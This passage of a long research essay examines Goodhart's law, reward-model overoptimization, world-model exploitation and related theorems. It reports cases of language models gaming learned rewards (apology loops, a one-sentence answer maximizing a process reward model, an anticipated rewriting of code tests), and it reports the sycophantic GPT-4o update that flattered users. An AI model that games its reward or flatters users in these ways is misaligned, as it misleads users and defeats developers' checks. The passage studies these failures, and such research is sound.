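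Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. When value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, strong selection still increases true value without limit, whatever the correlation between the two. But they also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to go with low values. Selection then drives the true value down to its minimum, and it does so *faster* when the error's tail is lighter. A light tail is therefore not a reliable sign of safety unless one also knows how error and value are related. (Majka and El-Mhamdi also mention an earlier result that heavy tails can defeat KL penalties.)

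Error and value are probably related in practice. Thomas and Kwa consider using human ratings to select plans for making AI safe. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to rate, so the largest rating errors would occur on the plans with the largest effects. In some areas the relation could help, since people can check a formal proof efficiently however ambitious it is. Thomas and Kwa say they don't know whether the quality of AI safety plans has a heavy tail, and they recommend making sure that the rating errors don't have one.

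A proxy that leaves something out also tends to overrate bad options. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first this improves its research, but later its members stop caring about originality and send journals many versions of the same paper. The count doesn't include originality, so the department can raise its score by giving originality up. The options with the highest scores are then the ones that sacrifice the most of what the proxy leaves out.

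### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law started in 1975 as an economist's remark about monetary policy, and people now use it for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse with a noisy proxy. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the true value is lower than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. The noisy proxy in the table shows how harmless this effect can be.

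*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection picks options very different from those where people observed the connection between proxy and objective. One cause is that the learned relationship was too simple. Suppose diners' enjoyment of a dish depends on the number of spoonfuls of sugar s and equals s − s²/10. If every dish in the comments had at most one spoonful, a model that learned "enjoyment equals s" would never be wrong by more than 0.1 on those dishes. The best dish has five spoonfuls and is worth 2.5. A program that maximizes the model's prediction and can add up to twenty spoonfuls will add all twenty, for a predicted enjoyment of 20 and an actual enjoyment of −20. The model satisfies the 2ε bound on dishes with at most one spoonful, but the program can also choose dishes with more.

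The connection itself can also change at some point, and no amount of data from before that point would show it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it can handle. Garrabrant's earlier post gives a simpler example, in which the proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and the true value is the same number, except at 1,000, where it is 0. The proxy is exactly right in 1,000 cases out of 1,001, but the option with the highest score is one of the two worst.

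Limits on what is possible can have the same effect. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the proxy and the true value are positively correlated, but only combinations inside a large circle are possible. A moderate search improves both. A very large search ends at the point of the circle with the highest proxy score, where the true value is only average. The correlation among typical options doesn't hold at this extreme because the shape of the circle determines which option scores highest.

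*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure breaks its connection to the objective. For example, a teacher who changes recorded grades improves the measure without teaching students more. Similarly, someone might build so many windmills where a model predicts strong wind that they slow the wind down. The model's prediction may have been right before the windmills were built.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated something similar with a recommendation algorithm that influences its users' tastes. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape what users said they wanted, but was otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test score and true score had a correlation of 0.8. The highest test score was 61,099, but the version that got it had a true score of 986. The best true score of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang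 present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own goals look for places where the proxy is wrong. In the usual story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a programmer whose employer rewards lines of code can write a script that produces useless ones.

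The claim that approximate values fail under optimization depends mainly on the extremal variant. The regressional variant is too mild to support it, and the other two require someone to act on the measure or to have different goals. How often extremal failures occur depends on how a learned proxy scores unfamiliar options, which only experiments can show.

### Discounting high scores

If high scores tend to be too high, one remedy is to trust them less. Smith and Winkler propose doing this with Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with earlier expectations. The decision maker starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how valuable options are likely to be before anyone estimates them. The decision maker then specifies how accurate the estimates are, calculates each option's expected value given its estimate, and chooses the option with the highest expected value.

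For the noisy proxy in the table, this means halving every score. The winner's expected value is then 2.29, which is correct on average, so there is no more disappointment. The same option still wins, because halving the scores doesn't change their order.

Errors can change which option is chosen when some scores are more reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but whoever labeled them added the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to each count. The highest of these nine labels is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

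Bayes' rule can prevent this mistake if the prior is right. Suppose the person choosing expects boxes to contain about 45 coins, give or take 5. The dice add noise with a standard deviation of about 8, so the estimate for the box marked 60 drops to about 49, and the person picks the reliable box. If the person instead expects 45 coins, give or take 10, the estimate drops only to about 54, and the person picks the box marked 60. The two cases differ only in the assumption about how much boxes vary.

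The same problem is more serious with the nearly perfect proxy. Anyone who knew about the flaw would treat a score of 6 as a warning, since a flawed option is about a billion times more likely to score that high than an ordinary one. But someone who had checked 500 options and found no errors might conclude that the proxy is exact, and so not discount a high score when it needs discounting.

Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. *AISC team report*, on ways to soften optimization, explains why they are especially hard to get under strong optimization. The actions that look best are usually very different from those the designers have much data on, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior about how trustworthy the proxy is for them. The calculation may also be too large to do exactly.

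Abram Demski once argued that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), where he also questioned whether uncertainty about the objective would be enough. In the discussion of the post, he describes a more modest requirement, that a system should correct any regular pattern in its own errors. If options with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, the system should learn to lower such scores, and other options may then rank highest. This works for errors the system has observed many times, but Demski acknowledges that extreme scores it has rarely encountered would remain a concern.

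## What happens when a learned reward model is optimized?

A real reward model might behave like the noisy proxy, which held up under a large search, or like the nearly perfect one, which failed. Finding out requires raising the optimization pressure in steps and measuring the true objective at each step. If people do the measuring, they need to make an enormous number of judgments, because the differences between steps are small.

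Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgments by using a model to make them instead. Most later work on the subject starts from their experiment.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which OpenAI had trained on human choices, and treated its scores as the true objective. They used this "gold model" to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. It cost almost nothing to score the results with the gold model at every stage.

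The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The curves were regular enough to fit with two short formulas. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy's average. The number α describes how fast the gold score rises early on, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces the gains. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trying several, and the second can't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. But they chose the first after seeing results for only up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold score well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

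For best-of-n sampling nobody has to estimate the KL divergence, because it follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If an output has a higher proxy score than a fraction u of the starting policy's outputs, best-of-n returns it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the starting policy does. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the outputs best-of-n returns, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Ten samples give a KL of 1.4, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.

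Best-of-n is a gentle form of search. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 samples, but losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, since each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also needs far more KL for the same improvement, so a KL of 10 doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

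Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit proxies of every size, while β shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy delayed the decline. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

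Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that error through a larger model or more data. They found weak evidence for this. If they are right, average error is a better guide than the nearly perfect proxy suggests, at least among reward models built in the same way from the same kind of data.

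A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was nearly the same for both. This does not fit the expectation that more capable systems exploit a proxy harder, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are very small by current standards.

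Independent normal noise would not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. In this respect, the reward models they tested were more like the nearly perfect proxy than the noisy one.

### What the gold model cannot show

An optimized chatbot can fail its users because the proxy differs from the judgments it learned from, or because those judgments differ from what people want. The gold-model experiment measures only the first difference, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *look* as if it was grasping a ball. A person watching through a camera can mistake this for a real grasp, but the experiment can't reproduce that kind of error because the gold model's scores count as correct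 by definition.

The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of networks, so they may share mistakes. If they do, the gold score would stay high on some outputs people would dislike, and the experiment would understate the damage from optimization. Gao and colleagues also say that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems capable of doing so.

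The rise and fall does show up with human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a recent language model to reply to patients as a counselor and to write short stories, two tasks whose results no program can check. The counseling reward model was fitted to the judgments of clinical psychologists, and the writing reward model to people's choices between stories. Outside benchmarks stood in for true quality. Over 200 training steps, the reward kept climbing in both tasks, but the counseling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end, and the writing benchmark from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

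These losses of 9% and 7% from the peak are far from catastrophic. In counseling, most of the loss was in how natural and unformulaic the replies were, a score that fell from 3.29 to 2.52. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. The counseling benchmark also uses a language model as its judge, so even the final evaluation involves no people. Baldo and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judge models and found the same decline.

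### How much accuracy more data buys

If a proxy fails because it is inaccurate, one would like to know what it costs to make it accurate enough. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in the true objective grows roughly as

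√min(log M, K)

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support any more optimization.

Their proof treats the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. The upper limit on the gain is then

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The canteen example illustrates the part with M. Suppose diners have compared dishes in 100 pairs. At most 200 dishes appear in those pairs, and the manager has no data on the others and can only assume they are average. The manager can therefore do no better than pick the best of 200 dishes. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit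 the prompt, which gives the second term.

The part of the bound that depends on K applies even to a manager who knows the exact value of every dish. A policy that must stay within a KL divergence of K from its starting point can't put most of its probability on outputs that were too rare at the start. Its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K).

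Aouad and colleagues also show that a method can nearly reach the upper bound. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all of these answers. It then chooses the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so when data is the limiting factor, the method's gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of only about √2.

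The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected value given the comparisons, much as Smith and Winkler recommend for investments. Optimizing that proxy too hard wastes effort but does no harm on average, so this theory doesn't produce a decline. The declines in the experiments therefore can't come from a shortage of data alone. They also depend on how a network scores answers unlike any it has compared, since it may give one a high score when an average score would be the sensible guess.

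To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation for the larger proxies. When the researchers made the labels noisy enough to change a third of them, it still accounted for about 95% to 96%.

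The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the square root is less certain. Where √log M accounted for 99.2%, plain log M accounted for 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant. The square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak from the gold scores, which a developer with real users can't do. They leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

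Because the gain grows so slowly, increasing it substantially takes far more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by 41%, and doubling it from its value at a thousand would take a trillion. In the experiment, 500 times as much data would raise it by 40%. When K equals log(pM), the corresponding number of samples in best-of-n is roughly proportional to M, so ten times the data justifies a search about ten times as large.

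This supports the claim that more accuracy only delays the failure, but some of the slowness is not caused by errors. Even a perfect proxy would produce gains only in proportion to √K, because exceptionally good answers are rare. The law also has no term for what the comparisons are about, so it would apply equally well to a model that learned to rank investments by their expected profit.

### What the exploited errors look like

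The errors found so far in reward-model training are mostly silly, whereas Yudkowsky's genie and Soares's enchanted broom did something drastic. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy came to apologize persistently, its reward rose, and the training run collapsed. The paper reports the case briefly and without numbers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. The reward model may have learned to favor apologies because people often prefer a polite refusal or a corrected answer, and both tend to come with an apology.

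In the counseling experiment, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the writing experiment, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, regardless of the prompt. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is fine, but becomes a problem when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect this repetition, just as the canteen's model leaves out the wish not to eat the same thing every day. That can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark still rose and then fell when they gave the reward model the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation.

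In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest why policies exploit surface features first. When a reward model reduces many qualities to one number, some easily produced features, such as length or a deferential tone, remain closely correlated with the score. Adding more of these features is easier for a policy than reasoning better, so training increases them. They expect more capable policies to go further, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check their code.

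Mathematics allows a cleaner measurement, since an answer is either right or wrong. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution, not just its result. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of these as the only reward for a small language model working on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With the first, Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never rose above 3–4%.

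To find out what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained policy scored 0.246 and the trained policy scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% can hardly have come from sound reasoning either, because so few of the answers were correct.

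The second process reward model, from the Qwen family, failed faster. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model penalizes mistakes and scores a solution by its worst step. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no mistake, so it gets the maximum score.

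Ordinary testing had given little warning. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions that nobody had optimized, the scores changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, and they concluded that such models had largely overcome the old biases toward length and style. (They tested a larger version of Skywork than the one they used in training, so the comparison isn't exact.) They also searched for strings of text that would raise the score of a wrong solution. The search raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954 on the small Skywork model but failed on Qwen. Yet training reached a perfect score on Qwen and not on Skywork. The inserted text left the wrong steps in place, and one bad step is enough to keep the score down, whereas training could remove those steps.

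The experiment is less informative about capable policies. A model this small solves almost no AIME problems to begin with, so training had very few correct solutions to reward. A policy that often got the answer right might have improved for a while before it got worse, as Gao and colleagues' policies did.

Some errors also go unexploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted four biases in a language model that graded answers. The biases favored certain words, a certain format, a certain tone, or answers that praised themselves. The researchers tried each bias on two sets of tasks, and in two of the eight combinations, training never exploited the bias. They suspect that the policy produced the favored behavior too rarely for training to reinforce it, and that a much longer run might have found it. If so, a proxy's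 worst error matters only once the search can reach it. Best-of-n and short training runs are then safer than a worst-case analysis suggests, but they would become less safe with stronger optimization.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is another easy way to get a high score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found that they still have problems with sycophancy, length and overconfidence.

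On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also said that in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse.

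A learned reward was therefore probably an important part of the cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how important. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed only the thumbs signal. It also said the older reward signal had been working against the flattery, so the problem was as much the balance between the two proxies as either proxy itself.

The failure also seems different from the one that Gao and colleagues measured. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that predicted every click correctly would still reward flattery. The fault then lies in the difference between what users click and what they want from an assistant, which a gold model leaves out and more clicks would not have fixed. OpenAI's tests before the release had much the same weakness. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version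 liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had reacted well.

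## Does a learned model of the world also fail when a planner optimizes against it?

Model exploitation, in which a planner picks a plan because the world model is wrong about it, is the main challenge to the claim that a planner can work with approximate facts but not approximate values. The more closely it resembles the failures of reward models, the less the difference between facts and values can explain why approximate values fail.

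### An agent trained inside its own model of a game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). First, an agent that moved at random played 10,000 games. From the recordings, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player was about to die. Together, the two networks formed a world model that could stand in for the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this model.

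In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting during some games. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually succeeds by reaching situations unlike the training data, where the world model is wrong. The controller also received the world model's internal state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

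The objective here was survival time, which is what Ha and Schmidhuber wanted to maximize. All the errors were in the predictions of what would happen.

To counter this, they made the simulated game more random. The world model produces a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how much the frames drawn from it vary. More variation makes it harder for a controller to rely on any one flaw in the model. The table shows how controllers trained at five temperatures scored in the world model and then in 100 real games.

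| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, and an average of 750 counts as solving it. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the world model. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less from it.

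The top row is probably not a case of exploitation, though it looks like the most dramatic one. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so any controller gets a nearly perfect score and none can learn to dodge. This failure would occur with hardly any search, because the world model leaves out the main danger. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of search exploiting a flaw, but Ha and Schmidhuber give no separate figures for them.

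They also used a similar world model in a racing game, where it caused no such trouble. The controller trained on the actual track and received the world model's internal state only as extra information. Its average score rose from 632 to 906, enough to solve the task, although this world model had also learned only from random driving. The real track determined the score, so the controller gained nothing by finding mistakes in the model. The two uses of the canteen's model differed in the same way.

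### Robots that practice in predicted video

Robot developers now train world models that generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Practicing in generated video is cheaper and safer than practicing on a real robot, but these models tend to show success where a real robot would fail.

*DreamTrue* (2026) tested this on three tasks for two-armed robots. It used world models to predict the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four policies, then compared the apparent success rates with the correct ones from a simulator. Existing world models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Based on a line fitted to the results, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to do so about 91% of the time. The worst policies therefore benefit most from the error, which is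 the pattern that made a nearly perfect proxy dangerous in the earlier comparison of two made-up proxies. The new model in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) attribute the optimism to the training data, which consists mostly of human demonstrations and therefore of successes. They compared a world model trained on six hours of demonstrations with one trained on six hours of a robot playing with objects by itself. On clips of successful attempts, the two were about equally accurate, with visual errors of 0.084 for the demonstration-trained model and 0.082 for the play-trained one. On clips of missed grasps, the play-trained model was more accurate, with an error of 0.066 compared with 0.080.

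The difference mattered when Yin and colleagues trained policies inside the models. The policies had first learned from ten or fewer demonstrations. Training in a world model built from robot play raised their success rate on the real robot by up to 65%. Training in the model built from demonstrations helped less and became unstable. The policy began to exploit cases where the model wrongly predicted success, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

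Yin and colleagues also found that long training could keep improving a policy's results in the world model while making it worse on the real robot. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern with reward models. The suggested remedies are also familiar: stopping training early based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to where it started.

Exploitation sometimes did surprisingly little harm, though. In several runs, a policy that had learned actions that were useless in reality but highly rewarded in the world model still often worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suspect that the situations in which the world model rewarded those actions never arose in reality, so the policy rarely used them and kept the useful behavior it had learned. They report no figures for this observation or for the decline under long training, so it's hard to say which is more typical.

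*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked a policy's success during training in both a learned world model and LIBERO, the simulator of robot tasks that the model had learned to imitate. Success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed only after the researchers retrained the world model on the improved policy's behavior.

An exploitable world model can still produce a much better policy. For policies that had learned from very few demonstrations, optimizing against the imperfect model raised average success in LIBERO from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly in LIBERO, with the same limit of 2,500 attempts per group of tasks, reached only 44.6%. On real robots, the method raised success from 51% to 80% with one arm and from 16% to 29% with a less precise arm.

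These robot experiments don't isolate errors about facts as cleanly as the Doom experiment does, because both projects used a second learned model to judge whether the generated video showed progress or success. If a policy earns a reward for a grasp that would have failed on a real robot, the error may be in the video or in the second model's assessment of it. The Doom experiment shows that errors about facts can cause the failure by themselves, but the robot results don't show how much of the failure those errors cause in practice.

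The problem is also older than learned world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) notes that robot controllers designed in simulators routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics, and cites work on this from 1995. A design can score best in the simulator and fail when built. An economist made the related point in 1976 that a policy derived from a model of the economy can fail once people adapt to the policy.

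False beliefs can also do serious harm without any search for high scores. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along.

### Why a wrong ranking almost always exists

The experiments show that world models can fail under optimization. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether any imperfect world model could avoid this failure, and uses one definition for errors in both world models and rewards.

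The value of a policy is the total reward it should earn, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose there are two ways of calculating this value, J₁ and J₂. They have a *value inversion* if there are two policies A and B such that

J₁(A) > J₁(B) and J₂(B) > J₂(A)

Suppose one calculation ranks policy A above policy B, and a second ranks B above A. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this inversion model exploitation when the calculations share a reward function but use different world models, one of which may be the true one. It is reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022, when the calculations share a world model but use different reward functions. Both definitions apply whenever such a pair of policies exists, even if nobody finds it.

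Skalse and colleagues had already proved that a proxy reward ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round (an inversion) unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result assumes that policies can vary continuously, so that a policy may choose an action 50% of the time, or 50.1%, or anything in between. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards, so that doubling every reward doubles the value. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof doesn't work for world models.

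Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a proof that covers both approximate values and learned world models. Each way of calculating value is like a map of hilly country, where every point is a policy and its height is that policy's value.

1. The hills are smooth, because value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Away from any flat spot, each map therefore has a definite uphill direction at each point.
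2. If the two maps have different uphill directions at some point, there is a direction that leads up on one map and down on the other. A small step forward and a small step back along it give two policies that the maps rank in opposite orders, which is a value inversion.
3. If the uphill directions are the same throughout some region, however small, they must be the same everywhere, because the behavior of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere else. The maps then rank every pair of policies in the same order.

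So unless one of the maps gives every policy the same value, they either rank every pair of policies the same way or contain an inversion. This holds whether the maps disagree because of the rewards or because of the world models. The argument therefore includes the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case and extends its conclusion to world models. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out an inversion, since the theorem applies to them too.

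This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the two policies in step 2 can be extremely close together and their values may differ very little. Among policies whose true value is within 0.001 of the best, an inversion can lower the true value by at most 0.001.

The inversion may also not affect which policy the planner chooses, since ranking two mediocre policies in the wrong order does no harm if the best one still comes first. In one of the paper's examples, the world model mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance and still ranks every policy in a simple family correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety.

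### What a wrong objective can do that a false belief can't

The paper also finds a difference between the two kinds of error. Any ranking that a wrong world model reverses, a wrong reward function could have reversed too. Suppose the true world ranks A above B and the learned model ranks B above A. Keep the true world, and count how often each policy takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. Then invent a reward for each action in each situation, equal to B's count minus A's count. This reward pays for whatever B does more often than A, so B wins:

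new value of B − new value of A = sum of (B's count − A's count)² > 0

Some errors in the reward have effects that no error in the world model could produce. Suppose the true reward is one point for every press of the left button, wherever the agent is, and the proxy gives one point for every press of the right button instead. The proxy reverses the ranking of "always press left" and "always press right". No false belief about what the buttons do could reverse it, because neither reward depends on what happens after the press.

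This supports the view that values are special, since a wrong objective can fail in more ways than a false belief. But it doesn't show that wrong objectives are more common or do more damage. The invented reward may look nothing like a proxy anyone would train, and the proof doesn't limit how far it can be from the true reward.

Another difference appears when a planner chooses from a fixed, finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, every reward function then has an imperfect proxy that is useful and never reverses a ranking. Such a proxy can treat unequal policies as equal. For example, a canteen model might rank both fish and soup above frying fat, but score the fish and soup the same even though one is better.

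Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the same conditions don't guarantee such a partner for a world model. They present this as bad news, but their counterexample doesn't show that world models are harder to make safe. Of its three policies, one earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and one always falls in between, whatever the world does. Every world model, however wrong, therefore ranks them correctly, so there is no imperfect partner of the required kind.

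### How far ahead an imperfect world model can support planning

Some inversion nearly always exists, so the practical question is how large it can be. Bhamidipaty and colleagues count an inversion as larger than a tolerance ε only if the two options differ in value by more than ε in both calculations. They work out how accurate a world model has to be to rule out inversions larger than ε.

The answer depends on the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead a planner takes into account. It is h = 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts relative to the same reward one step earlier. At γ = 0.9, h is 10. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value greater than h.

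The transition error δ is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the true probability of any set of next states and the probability the world model predicts for it. If δ is 0.01, none of these predictions is off by more than one percentage point.

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much an error in the world model can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original limit was very loose, to the point of being useless at commonly used discount factors, and found the tightest possible one. If the rewards are known exactly, the distortion D is at most

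D = h − h / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

The canteen shows where this comes from. Suppose it earns one point every day it is open. If it never burns down, its value is h. If it has a probability δ of burning down for good each day, its value is h / [1 + (h − 1)δ]. A world model that omits the risk of fire therefore overvalues the canteen by exactly D. With a horizon of h = 11 and a daily risk of δ = 1%, the canteen is worth 11/1.1 = 10 instead of 11, so D = 1.

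An inversion larger than ε requires the errors in the values of the two policies to add up to more than 2ε. Neither error can exceed D, so there can be no such inversion if D is at most ε. For a tolerance of 1, this condition becomes

h(h − 1)δ ≤ 1 + (h − 1)δ

(h − 1)²δ ≤ 1

h ≤ 1 + 1/√δ

A transition error of 0.01 therefore guarantees safety up to an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 guarantees it up to 101. Making the world model a hundred times more accurate lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead. For other tolerances, the longest safe horizon is

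H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

No better guarantee is possible with only this information. Suppose the canteen can cook with gas, which brings a 1% daily risk of fire, or electricity, which brings none. If the world model swaps these risks, its values are 11 for gas and 10 for electricity, when the true values are 10 and 11. The gap between the two values is exactly 1 at a horizon of 11 and grows at longer horizons.

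Most errors are less damaging than this. For two world models with inversions at a horizon of 10, the formula allowed inversions of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest that occurred were 0.66 and 4.35. Even with the guarantee, the planner could lose up to 2ε, rather than ε, by choosing a policy that the model rates only slightly above a better one. This matches the earlier bound for proxies with a limited worst-case error.

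The robot experiments fit the idea that errors accumulate over the horizon. Jiang and colleagues started some of their simulated attempts near the decisive moment of a task, such as a grasp, so that the world model had fewer steps to predict before reaching it. Without this change, average success on two groups of tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 79.7%.

### Comparing errors in rewards with errors about the world

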